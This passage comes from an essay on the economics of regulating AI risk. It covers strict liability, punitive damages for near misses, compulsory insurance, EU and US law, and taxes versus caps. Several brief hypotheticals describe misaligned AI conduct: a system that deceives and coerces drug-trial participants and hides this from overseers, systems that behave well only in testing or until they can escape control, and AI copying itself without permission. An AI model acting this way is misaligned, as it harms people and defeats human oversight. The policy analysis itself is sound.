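However, the two rules lead to different numbers of deployments. The q-th deployment is worth 100 − q and costs 20 to run. Under strict liability, testing and expected damages raise the provider's cost to 50 per deployment, so it stops at 50 deployments, which is best for society. Under negligence, the provider pays only 30 per deployment for running and testing, while victims bear the expected harm of 20, so it continues to 70. The last 20 deployments cost society more than they are worth, for a total loss of ½ × 20 × 20 = 200.

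Negligence is also harder for courts to apply. Under strict liability, they only need to determine what caused the harm and how large it was, but under negligence they must also decide which precautions were worth taking. That is difficult in AI cases because nobody knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe. A victim would have to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury.

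Courts also tend to ask narrow questions about care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of someone driving a large car who runs over a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was necessary or whether a smaller car would have done. Similarly, a court would probably not ask whether a developer should have released a poorly understood model at all. If the developer had run the standard tests and a criminal still got round the safeguards to run a huge scam, the victims would probably lose in court.

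Strict liability can make victims careless, because they expect full compensation. Shavell explains that courts can correct this by refusing damages to victims who did not take reasonable care. A hospital that had ignored security updates for years might then recover nothing after an AI-assisted attack.

### When liability works better than regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; journal version 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. It remains a standard framework.

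Liability works better when companies know more than the government about the risk and how to reduce it. This favours liability for AI, because the companies that build it have most of the expertise.

A company ignores any damages beyond what it owns, because it can't pay them. This favours liability for a faulty customer-service chatbot, whose harm the company can probably pay for, and regulation for anything that could kill thousands of people.

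Victims may not sue because they don't know that an AI system harmed them, or because each loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A company whose database an AI agent deletes will probably sue, but voters misled by AI-generated propaganda will not.

Lawsuits are expensive, but they happen only after harm, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones. Liability therefore costs much less to administer than regulation when harm is rare and there are thousands of companies, but only slightly less when just a handful of companies train the most capable models.

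A government can use both liability and safety regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that regulators lack perfect information and that injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Under these assumptions, neither instrument alone reduces risk by the right amount, and using both is generally better.

### Developers that cannot pay

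A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Suppose a start-up with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the start-up's own expected loss is only $10 million. A $50 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm. The start-up would not buy it, because its own expected loss would fall by only $5 million.

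*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews studies of environmental damage that find strong evidence of this effect. Trout then asks whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta clearly could, but in 2025 many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to ask investors for the money. Both have since become much richer, which strengthens Trout's conclusion that inability to pay is not the main problem with the largest developers.

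That conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure, which reflects how much insurers can cover, not how much harm AI could cause. If courts valued a life at $10 million, $20 billion would pay for 2,000 deaths. A catastrophe that did $1 trillion of harm would probably bankrupt any of these companies, so every developer is judgment-proof for harm on that scale.

### Weil's proposal

Weil wants to change liability law so that developers also pay for risks of this size. The proposal has three parts.

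The first is strict liability. People who blast rock with dynamite or keep a pet tiger must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were, because US law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil thinks courts should treat the training and use of powerful, poorly understood AI systems the same way.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that this might hinder innovation. Weil replies that a developer who has to pay for harm will hold back only when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit. If AI also benefits people who do not pay for it, the government can subsidise those uses directly, which is more precise than letting developers ignore the harm they cause.

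The second part is compulsory insurance, with the required amount rising with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a system only if it could buy affordable coverage or had enough capital to cover the risk itself. Some developers think catastrophe is very unlikely, so the threat of damages barely affects them. An insurer would be more cautious because it would have to pay. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil suggests combining the insurance requirement with licensing. The regulator would decide how much insurance a system needs instead of simply approving or rejecting it.

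The third part deals with harm too large for any company or insurer to pay for. After such a catastrophe, victims could recover only a small part of their losses, and the courts might not be working, or no one might have survived. Weil would therefore make developers pay for the risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The court would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to reflect the catastrophe that could have followed.

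Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

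This award makes the developer bear the whole risk only if a near miss was certain to happen. Otherwise, the award has to be larger. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm beyond what its developer and insurers could pay. The expected unpaid harm is $10 million. If there is a 1% chance of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit, the punitive damages must be $10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion for the developer's expected payment to equal the expected unpaid harm.

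Suppose a $4 million safeguard would halve the risk of catastrophe. Without punitive damages, the developer gains nothing from preventing harm it could never pay for. Punitive damages make the safeguard worth buying, because it halves the award to $500 million and saves the developer $5 million in expected damages.

### Firms that suppress the warning signs

A developer might prevent some near misses without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. For example, it could train its system never to deceive patients in drug trials without making it any more honest elsewhere. If this halved the chance of a near miss to 0.5% and the award stayed at $1 billion, the developer's expected cost would fall to $5 million, but a catastrophe would be just as likely.

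Weil's formula is meant to prevent this. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a measure that reduces only the smaller harms would not reduce the punitive damages a developer expects to pay. In the example, the award would rise to $2 billion, but the expected cost would stay at $10 million. Awards would also be highest where preventing the smaller harm would do the most to prevent the larger one.

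This protection fails if the developer eliminates all near misses, because courts then have no case in which to award damages. Weil acknowledges this worry in the interview.

Developers might also conceal near misses, and the proposal gives them a stronger reason to, because an incident that would have cost a few million dollars in compensation could now cost a billion. Economists have long argued that punitive damages should be higher when injurers often escape detection, so courts could raise the awards further, but that would make concealment more tempting. Duties to report serious incidents, like those in California's 2025 law, seem a more promising remedy.

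### Catastrophes without warning

Weil accepts that the proposal would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by a near miss. The rarer near misses are, the larger each award must be, until nobody can pay it. The most harm that punitive damages can cover is the largest sum insurers can pay, multiplied by the number of near misses for every catastrophe. Weil puts the largest current policies at about $10 billion, so the limit would be $10 trillion (a million deaths at $10 million per life) if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, and $100 billion (10,000 deaths) if there were only ten.

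Weil has two partial answers. First, if a law sets out the damages in advance, the threat of having to pay them can make developers careful, even if no near miss ever reaches court. Second, even if one system would fail without warning, a slightly different one might give a warning, so a developer could not count on avoiding a lawsuit. Where warnings are still unlikely, Weil would consider other policies, such as requiring approval before release.

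Some near misses seem to happen. For example, OpenAI's models did limited harm when they hacked Hugging Face, and a court could have asked how much worse it might have been. But Weil also points out that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. So liability is weakest against the systems best at hiding their intentions.

### Whether courts can estimate the risk

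A jury would have to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about it. Weil replies that every policy relies on such an estimate, even if nobody states it. A regulator deciding how strict to make a safety rule is also judging how large the risk is. The jury makes its estimate after a particular system has failed in a particular way, and can hear experts from both sides.

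Juries would not need to be accurate in every case. If half awarded $2 billion and half awarded nothing, a developer would still expect to pay $1 billion on average. But this only works if the developer can pay the larger sum. If it has only $1.2 billion, the average falls to $600 million. Juries would also have to judge the risk as it looked when the developer released the system, which is hard to do after seeing the system fail.

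Hanson has suggested limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula, in which damages rise with the number of warning signs on a checklist. In the interview, Weil objects that many of the signs are matters of degree and do not deserve equal weight. A legislature could still impose a formula if researchers found one that tracked the risk well, but Weil does not think they have.

US law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Constitution limits how far these damages can exceed compensation. In Weil's example, they are 200 times compensation. Judges could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but Weil does not expect them to and thinks legislation is more likely to succeed. With legislation, developers would also know what to expect before the first case.

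Even with these changes, liability would not cover some harms. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of a developer that publishes information that helps its competitors catch up. If the leading company then rushes out a dangerous system, the people it harms cannot realistically sue the developer that published the information. Liability also does little to encourage safety research that benefits the whole industry, or to restrain governments that use AI.

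### Insurance as private regulation

Insurance can make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. But the insurer then has a reason to prevent accidents, and it may be better at this than its customers. Trout examines when insurers' efforts outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research.)

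An insurer can inspect its customers, charge careless ones more, make them bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover them until they improve. Cyber insurers, for example, have required companies to protect accounts with more than a password. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the US government did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. One study found that safer drivers were more likely to let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount, and that these drivers then became 30% safer.

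Trout finds that insurers make the most effort when they cover a few large companies for large sums. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, do best. An insurer with little competition has more reason to pay for safety research, because rivals cannot use the results to win its customers.

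Insurers do less to reduce risk when they sell many small policies. Inspecting each customer would cost too much, so they set prices by rough measures such as a company's size and industry. In a new market they often sell limited cover cheaply to attract customers and collect data on losses. Such insurance can still discourage risky activity by making it more expensive, but it gives an individual company little reason to be more careful.

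Insurers often refuse to cover new catastrophic risks at all, because a single loss could ruin them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, affordable terrorism insurance largely disappeared until the US government intervened. Insurers also struggle with harms that take decades to appear, such as those from asbestos, because by then the responsible company may no longer exist.

Insurers can make matters worse, because they want to reduce payouts, which they can do without reducing harm. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who kept damaging evidence hidden. Insurers have more reason to do this under a negligence rule, where a clever legal argument can defeat a claim. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry might prefer safety standards to stay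 low. Strict liability makes preventing harm a better investment.

### What insurers cover now

Insurance brokers told researchers that existing policies would probably cover most of the AI losses seen by 2025, such as those from false statements by chatbots or copyright violations. Few of these policies mentioned AI. A policy for professional mistakes might cover a company whose AI agent wrote faulty code, and a general liability policy might cover an injury caused by an AI-controlled machine. When a policy's wording is unclear, US courts tend to favour the policyholder.

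Insurers have begun to remove this accidental cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, announced exclusions for generative AI in late 2025. Start-ups including Armilla AI, Testudo, AiShelter and Trout's employer have begun selling policies specifically for AI, as have the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re. Trout finds that these products cover only small and medium-sized accidents that harm customers. They may help a business choose a reliable AI supplier but do little for outsiders.

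Catastrophes remain almost entirely uninsured. Policies usually exclude warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure such as the power grid. They also limit the total payment for each mistake. If one mistake leads to 50 lawsuits and the limit is $5 million, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all of them.

### Compulsory insurance for the leading developers

Trout concludes that insurers could do a lot to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, but only if governments make the right kind of insurance compulsory. Compulsion is needed mainly because developers are racing for market share, gain little from safety research that rivals can copy, and tend to have overconfident founders, rather than because they cannot pay. A disaster at one company would also damage the reputation of the others, but no company can make the rest act safely.

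A law that required many companies to buy about $100 million of general AI cover would achieve little. Insurers would exclude the worst risks and compete on price, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

Trout instead proposes a law that would require only a few leading developers to carry insurance, of at least $2 billion each, and only against specific catastrophic risks. Developers could not buy this insurance from their own subsidiaries, and insurers would need a strong financial rating. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the insured amount. They would probably not offer cover above about $500 million.

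The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, as US nuclear operators did after the Three Mile Island accident. If the developers refused, it would force insurance companies to jointly cover them at a higher price. Trout expects a mutual to fund shared safety research, borrow engineers from its members and let developers police one another.

The price would be a poor measure of a developer's safety, at least at first. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which would be fair if the insurer had a 10% chance each year of paying out the full amount. Most of that price would reflect the insurer's ignorance, so a developer that halved its risk might see little reduction. Trout accepts that pricing would be difficult but points out that insurers could still require particular safeguards.

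A mutual would also leave developers regulating themselves, and they might agree on low standards. Trout argues that regulators should stay strong enough to threaten tougher rules. The insurance would pay for very little of the harm, because $2 billion is only a five-hundredth of the cost of the catastrophe in Weil's example. The main benefit would come from having an organisation whose job was to look for such risks.

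### The law in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A court can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that a victim would find it excessively difficult to prove one, or if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

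This is close to strict liability, but with gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, so a company that loses business because of a faulty AI system cannot claim. Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, although a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. This could be a large exception for systems that even their developers do not fully understand.

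In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on the law of each member state.

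### Lawsuits and bills in the United States

In the United States, liability for AI depends mostly on state law. Product liability law holds manufacturers strictly liable for manufacturing defects, but these rarely cause AI failures. If a design is dangerous, victims usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Weil expects this to be nearly as difficult as proving negligence.

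The best-known injury suits concern chatbots and young users. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI's chatbots heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including that the app's design was defective. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they were liable. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility.

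In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to a much larger payment of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a copyright suit claiming that it had downloaded pirated books. Shavell's conditions help explain why the suit succeeded. The authors could identify their books and share the cost of a joint suit, and Anthropic could pay.

Lawmakers disagree about whether to make such suits easier. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced the same year, would protect developers from some suits over AI systems that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use, if the developers publish enough information about those systems. Neither bill would make developers pay for a near-catastrophe.

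Anthropic took a position between these in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. It argued that a developer should be liable if a catastrophe occurred and its safety plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objects that best practice may not be good enough, and that a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or leaves nobody to sue.

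## Which instrument works best when the harm is unknown

A government has to choose a tax rate, a limit, a safety standard or a sum of damages without knowing how much harm AI will do, so its choice will probably be wrong. Economists have studied which instrument works best despite such mistakes, first in general and more recently for AI.

### Taxes and caps under uncertainty

The classic comparison of taxes and caps is Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). In it, a government has to set either a tax or a cap and keep to it for a while. The government does not know exactly what it costs firms to avoid harm, though the firms will find out.

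Let q be the amount of harm avoided. Each further unit costs more to avoid than the last, and C″ measures how quickly this marginal cost rises. Each further unit is also worth less to society than the last, and |B″| measures how quickly this marginal benefit falls. The government's uncertainty about the marginal cost is its variance, σ². The advantage of a tax over a cap is then

σ²(C″ − |B″|) / (2C″²).

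Suppose the government expects that avoiding 10 units of harm is best, because at that point avoiding one more would cost $10 and be worth $10. The true marginal cost is equally likely to be $1 higher or $1 lower than expected, so σ² = 1. Let C″ = 1, meaning that marginal cost rises by $1 with each unit avoided. If the government taxes harm at $10 a unit, firms avoid 9 units when costs are high and 11 when they are low. If it uses a cap instead, they avoid 10 either way.

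| | Marginal benefit falls steeply (4) | Marginal benefit falls gently (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount to avoid, if costs are high or low | 9.8 or 10.2 | 9.2 or 10.8 |
| Amount avoided under the tax | 9 or 11 | 9 or 11 |
| Amount avoided under the cap | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss from the tax's error | $1.60 | $0.025 |
| Expected loss from the cap's error | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| Advantage of the tax | −$1.50 | +$0.375 |

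When the marginal benefit of avoiding harm falls steeply, the best amount to avoid hardly depends on costs, so the cap is nearly right and the tax lets firms stray too far from that amount. This happens near a threshold, where slightly too much AI could bring disaster. If the marginal benefit falls gently instead, every unit of harm avoided is worth about $10, so the government can charge that as a tax and let firms, which know their own costs, decide how much harm to avoid.

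The slope of marginal cost, C″, matters too. If C″ were only 0.1, a $1 surprise would change the amount avoided by 10 units instead of one, and the tax would be worse than the cap by $7.50 even with the gently sloping benefit. If C″ were 10, the tax would be better by only about 5 cents. Weitzman concludes that taxes can be a disastrous choice far more often than caps. AI may be close to the dangerous low-C″ case because many copies do similar work at similar cost, so a slightly wrong tax could stop most of them or hardly any.

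Uncertainty about the harm itself does not appear in the formula. If the harm turns out to be worse than expected, firms prevent too little of it under either instrument, and the expected loss from this mistake is the same for both.

This changes if harm and the cost of avoiding it tend to be high together. Holding back a more capable AI system costs its owner more in lost earnings, and the system may also do more damage. Under a tax, firms would then hold back least when the harm was greatest. In the gentle example, a covariance of 0.5 between harm and the cost of avoiding it would turn the tax's advantage of $0.375 into a disadvantage of $0.125.

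Taxes do better when many firms have unrelated costs, because a tax leads the firms that can avoid harm cheaply to avoid more of it. With ten such firms, the tax in the steep example would be $0.30 better than quotas instead of $1.50 worse. But Weitzman compares the tax with a separate, fixed quota for each firm. If the ten firms could trade their quotas, the cap would be $0.15 better than the tax. The leading AI developers are also few and use similar technology, so their costs probably rise and fall together, which would weaken the case for a tax.

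The formula favours taxes for harms that build up steadily, such as carbon emissions from data centres, and caps for harms that become dangerous past a threshold. It does not account for disagreement about how dangerous AI is, or for the possibility of learning more about the danger.

### Developers who are more optimistic than regulators

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that can release a system to everyone at once or test it on a limited group first. The test may reveal how harmful the system is, and the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. The developer expects less harm than society does, and the regulator cannot observe how much less.

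Liability works less well when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. Suppose a release would earn the developer $40 million, and the regulator sees a 10% chance that it will do $1 billion of harm. The developer puts the chance at 1%, so it expects to pay $10 million in damages and goes ahead, although the regulator expects $100 million of harm. If the two agreed about the risk, and the developer could pay the damages, liability would lead to the right decision.

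A tax of $100 million, charged in advance, would stop this release whatever the developer believed. Choosing the right size for a test is harder. Suppose a test on m thousand people has a √m/10 chance of revealing whether the system is safe, and does $1 million more harm than good for every thousand people included. If the knowledge is worth $80 million to society, the expected net benefit in millions of dollars is 8√m − m, which is highest at m = 16, or 16,000 people.

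Optimistic developers value the test more because they expect good results followed by a profitable release. A developer that values the knowledge at $120 million will choose 16,000 people only if each thousand costs it $1.5 million. For one that values it at $160 million, the cost must be $2 million, so no single tax rate will lead both to choose 16,000. Asking developers about their beliefs does not help, because the more optimistic one would pretend to be worried in order to pay the lower rate.

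In Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage solution, the regulator first limits the test to 16,000 people. Both developers want a larger test, so both test on the maximum number allowed. The regulator then uses the results to approve the full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome without anyone knowing what the developer believes. Utah's pilot for AI prescriptions follows a similar pattern. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary test. In their model, developers run such tests unprompted, but on too many people.

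The result counts against ordinary taxes, which charge the same rate for every user. A tax that took all the developer's revenue unless the developer tested on exactly 16,000 people would work just as well, but it would effectively be a licence.

A more serious weakness is that the model uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate outcomes. If the developer is right and the regulator is too fearful, the scheme enforces the regulator's mistake. The scheme also relies on informative tests, so it could approve a system that behaves well only during testing. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay.

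### Planning for the worst case

A regulator may not even know what a developer will learn about a technology's dangers, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, model this problem with a developer that expands a technology step by step, cannot undo any step, and may learn privately about the danger as it goes. The regulator therefore looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

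That policy is a fixed entry fee combined with a hard quota. Suppose that, given what everyone knows at the start, l steps are expected to be worth 20l − l² million dollars to the developer and 4l − 2l² million to everyone else. The developer would prefer to take ten steps, and everyone else would prefer it to take one. The quota is four steps, which maximises the combined value, 24l − 3l². The fee is $64 million, the developer's entire expected gain from those four steps.

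Once the developer has paid the fee, each further step up to the quota costs it nothing extra. It can therefore respond to what it learns, and if it finds something alarming enough to make it stop early, society will also want it to stop. A charge for each step could make it stop when continuing would be better for society. The regulator in this example accepts $16 million of expected harm to everyone else in return for the fee. If the regulator cared less about revenue, it would set the quota closer to one step.

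A tax proportional to activity can perform arbitrarily badly in this model, because the developer grows more confident as time passes without a disaster. Suppose the technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of producing a warning at each step. After 20 steps without a warning, the developer can reasonably think the technology is 89% likely to be safe.

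That may be enough for a developer that bears little of the harm, but not for society. If the potential harm grows by 20% with each step while the chance of an undetected danger falls by 10%, the expected harm from going on until a warning appears rises by 8% a step (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). A constant charge for each step may not stop the developer, because its growing confidence can outweigh the charge. A hard quota stops the developer however confident it is, and so does a tax that rises steeply enough.

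The quota also stops a developer with excellent private evidence that its technology is safe, because the regulator cannot tell this developer from one that is only slightly reassured. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator that can gather its own evidence should raise or lower the quota as its beliefs change, which makes its expertise more valuable. A regulator that thought the worst case very unlikely might reasonably choose not to plan for it, and accept more risk in return for more benefit.

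### A speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) add that people can discover a technology's dangers by waiting as well as by using it more widely, since some side effects take time to appear. Wider use is risky because nobody can reverse it, while waiting delays the benefits.

The policy with the best worst-case outcome is now a limit on how far the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. This regulator charges no entry fee because it counts only benefits and harms, not revenue. Developers can expand the technology more slowly than the limit allows. The model assumes that they gain more than society from success or suffer less from failure, so a developer that holds back has probably learned something that would persuade society to hold back too.

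The speed limit is also what economists call time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has a reason to replace it later. Suppose the regulator also promised developers a subsidy for reaching the limit. Once a developer was partway there, the regulator would do better to cancel the subsidy, because the developer would then be more willing to stop if it found a problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adjustable speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and best in the worst case.

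Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower growth gives people time to develop defences, and that a speed limit is still the best policy even after accounting for this. The growth cap in Plan A is similar, but its fourfold annual limit is fixed, whereas their speed limit would rise or fall with the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how strict the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

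### How quickly to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that makes output grow faster but might cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries using the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely, so the best policy is to start with the industries where the technology could do the least harm and add others later.

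In the main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. If one occurred, half of the industries using the technology would be stuck with it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

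If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption here because the damage also grows with the technology's power. When future gains are very large, a short delay loses little compared with an irreversible disaster. This result holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

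These figures are a poor guide to how long AI should take to spread. In the example, the new technology starts no better than the old one, which accounts for part of the delay. By the model's formula, even the safest industry should wait about 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one. The figures also depend heavily on guesses about the risk, as does Jones's estimate of how much to spend on safety.

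Private firms would adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax can correct this if each industry has its own rate. If firms in one industry ignore damage worth twice their output, the right tax in the slower case starts at about 71% of their output and falls to about 30% after 20 years without a disaster.

A single tax rate for all industries works only if the industries that would do the most harm to society also bear the most harm themselves. Social media may be an exception, because AI-generated disinformation could damage democracy while making money for the platforms. A uniform tax would not make the platforms wait longer to adopt AI than less harmful industries. A temporary ban on AI in the most dangerous industries would. Acemoglu and Lensman find that combining the two policies is better than using either alone.

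The economist Joshua Gans reached a different conclusion about speed by changing one assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however widely people use the technology. Gans assumes that people learn only by using it. In Guerreiro and colleagues' summary of his result, learning can justify faster adoption if society can reverse that adoption.

### Why the models disagree

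Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of being dangerous. It would bring $10 billion of benefits a year if it is safe and do $30 billion of net harm a year if it is dangerous. A government can allow a full release, a one-fifth release or no release in the first year. In the second year it allows a full release unless it has learned that the system is dangerous. The table shows the expected benefit over both years, in billions of dollars.

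| How society learns, and whether it can reverse a release | Full release | One-fifth release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| By waiting; irreversible | 4 | 7.2 | 8 |
| Only by use; irreversible | 4 | 7.2 | 2 |
| Only by use; reversible | 10 | 8.4 | 2 |

Waiting is best in the first case, which resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's model. A full release is best in the last case, which resembles Gans's. In between, a small release is best because people learn about the danger without committing to much of it. If the potential harm were $50 billion a year, a small release would be best even when society could reverse it, because its expected benefit would be 7.6, compared with 6 for a full release. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a limited test in that case.

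Different AI systems fit different rows of the table. A developer can reverse a release if it runs the system on its own machines, but not if it has published the weights. Some dangers appear in laboratory tests, while others may appear only when millions of people use a system. The models are therefore more useful for deciding how quickly to release a particular system than for deciding how quickly to adopt AI as a whole.

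The models also disagree about taxes and liability. Acemoglu and Lensman's taxes work because firms and the government share beliefs about the risk, and the government knows how much harm each industry could do. Guerreiro and colleagues drop the assumption of shared beliefs. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares two competing lines of research and finds that liability often works better than advance restrictions. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that liability has little effect if the harm becomes clear only in the distant future, or if it exceeds what the developer can pay. Liability therefore looks most suitable for harms that are moderate and soon visible, and advance restrictions for harms that are severe and slow to appear.

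### What the models leave out

Guerreiro and colleagues consider one developer in one country. With several developers, each could wait for its rivals to run tests and then learn from the results. Developers might then test too little instead of too much, so the regulator would have to set a minimum size for tests as well as a maximum. Waiting also becomes more expensive, because a developer that slows down may lose customers to its rivals. A limit on each developer does not limit the total if new developers keep appearing.

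*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that each government can still use the original formula to choose between a tax and a cap, even when pollution crosses borders and governments act strategically. But this assumes that the uncertainties in different countries are unrelated. That is doubtful for AI, because countries use many of the same models and chips, so a surprise in one is likely to be a surprise in the others.

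Publishing a model's weights removes the second stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' scheme. It then reduces to a single decision to allow the release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and otherwise forbid it. A developer could still run a limited test on its own machines first, but this would not show what people might do after removing the safeguards.

All these models also assume that someone decides how much of the technology to use. Weitzman's firms respond to a tax, and in Koh and Sanguanmoo's models the technology grows only when its developer expands it. If AI systems could copy themselves without permission, their number could keep rising after the developer had stopped at its quota. A regulator would then need to set the quota low enough to keep that copying from starting, and it could not work out that level from any of these models.

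## What taxes, caps, licences and liability did in other markets

Governments have used all four instruments against other harms, in some cases for more than sixty years. Pollution that falls after a new law might have fallen anyway, so the most useful studies estimate what would have happened without the law. There are many such studies of carbon prices but few of liability.

### Carbon prices

Governments have introduced more than 70 carbon prices. About half are taxes on each tonne of carbon dioxide, and the rest are caps with tradable permits, which also put a price on each tonne. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 of these schemes. At least 17 schemes reduced emissions, by 5% to 21% compared with estimates of what emissions would have been without them. After correcting for journals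 being more likely to publish studies that find an effect, the range was 4% to 15%, with an average of about 7%.

Most of these schemes reduced emissions with low prices. Neither the choice between a tax and permits nor differences in price between countries explained why some schemes worked better than others. The finding about price is surprising, but the evidence for it is thin. Only nine studies measured how emissions responded to how high the price was, and the review found no studies of 18 of the 38 schemes that were running by 2015.

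Song, Hochman and Timilsina (2026), in *How Effective Are Emission Trading Systems in Reducing Emissions?*, estimate that the European Union's permits reduced carbon dioxide from electricity by 21.3% and total carbon dioxide by 15.6% between 2005 and 2020. The second figure is about twice the earlier review's estimate for Europe, which was about 7%. In South Korea, emissions kept rising at first under the permits, which later became more effective. New Zealand's scheme had no significant effect on national emissions, largely because it did not cover agriculture, the source of nearly half the total. A token tax that did not cover companies running models on their own machines could fail in the same way.

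A carbon price could also reduce emissions by shrinking the industries that pay it. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) tested this using French manufacturers' fuel records from before and after the European permits began. Firms in the scheme cut their emissions by 14–16% compared with similar firms outside it, mainly by investing in cleaner equipment, with no detectable loss of output or jobs. The permit price suggests that the last tonne they avoided cost no more than $53. However, a study of German manufacturers found no such reduction in emissions.

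All these schemes rely on the fact that burning a given amount of a fuel releases a known amount of carbon dioxide, so an authority can work out emissions from fuel records. An authority cannot use electricity records to work out how much harm an AI system does.

A carbon price that cuts emissions modestly can keep them lower for years, because the cost of burning fuel does not fall nearly as fast as the cost of running AI. Falling running costs would soon cancel an equally modest cut in the number of AI copies, as with Virginia's electricity tax.

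### Sulphur dioxide permits

The best-known cap on pollution began in the United States in 1995. It covered power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and was meant to halve them from their 1980 level. Each permit allowed one ton of emissions, and power companies could trade permits or save them for later.

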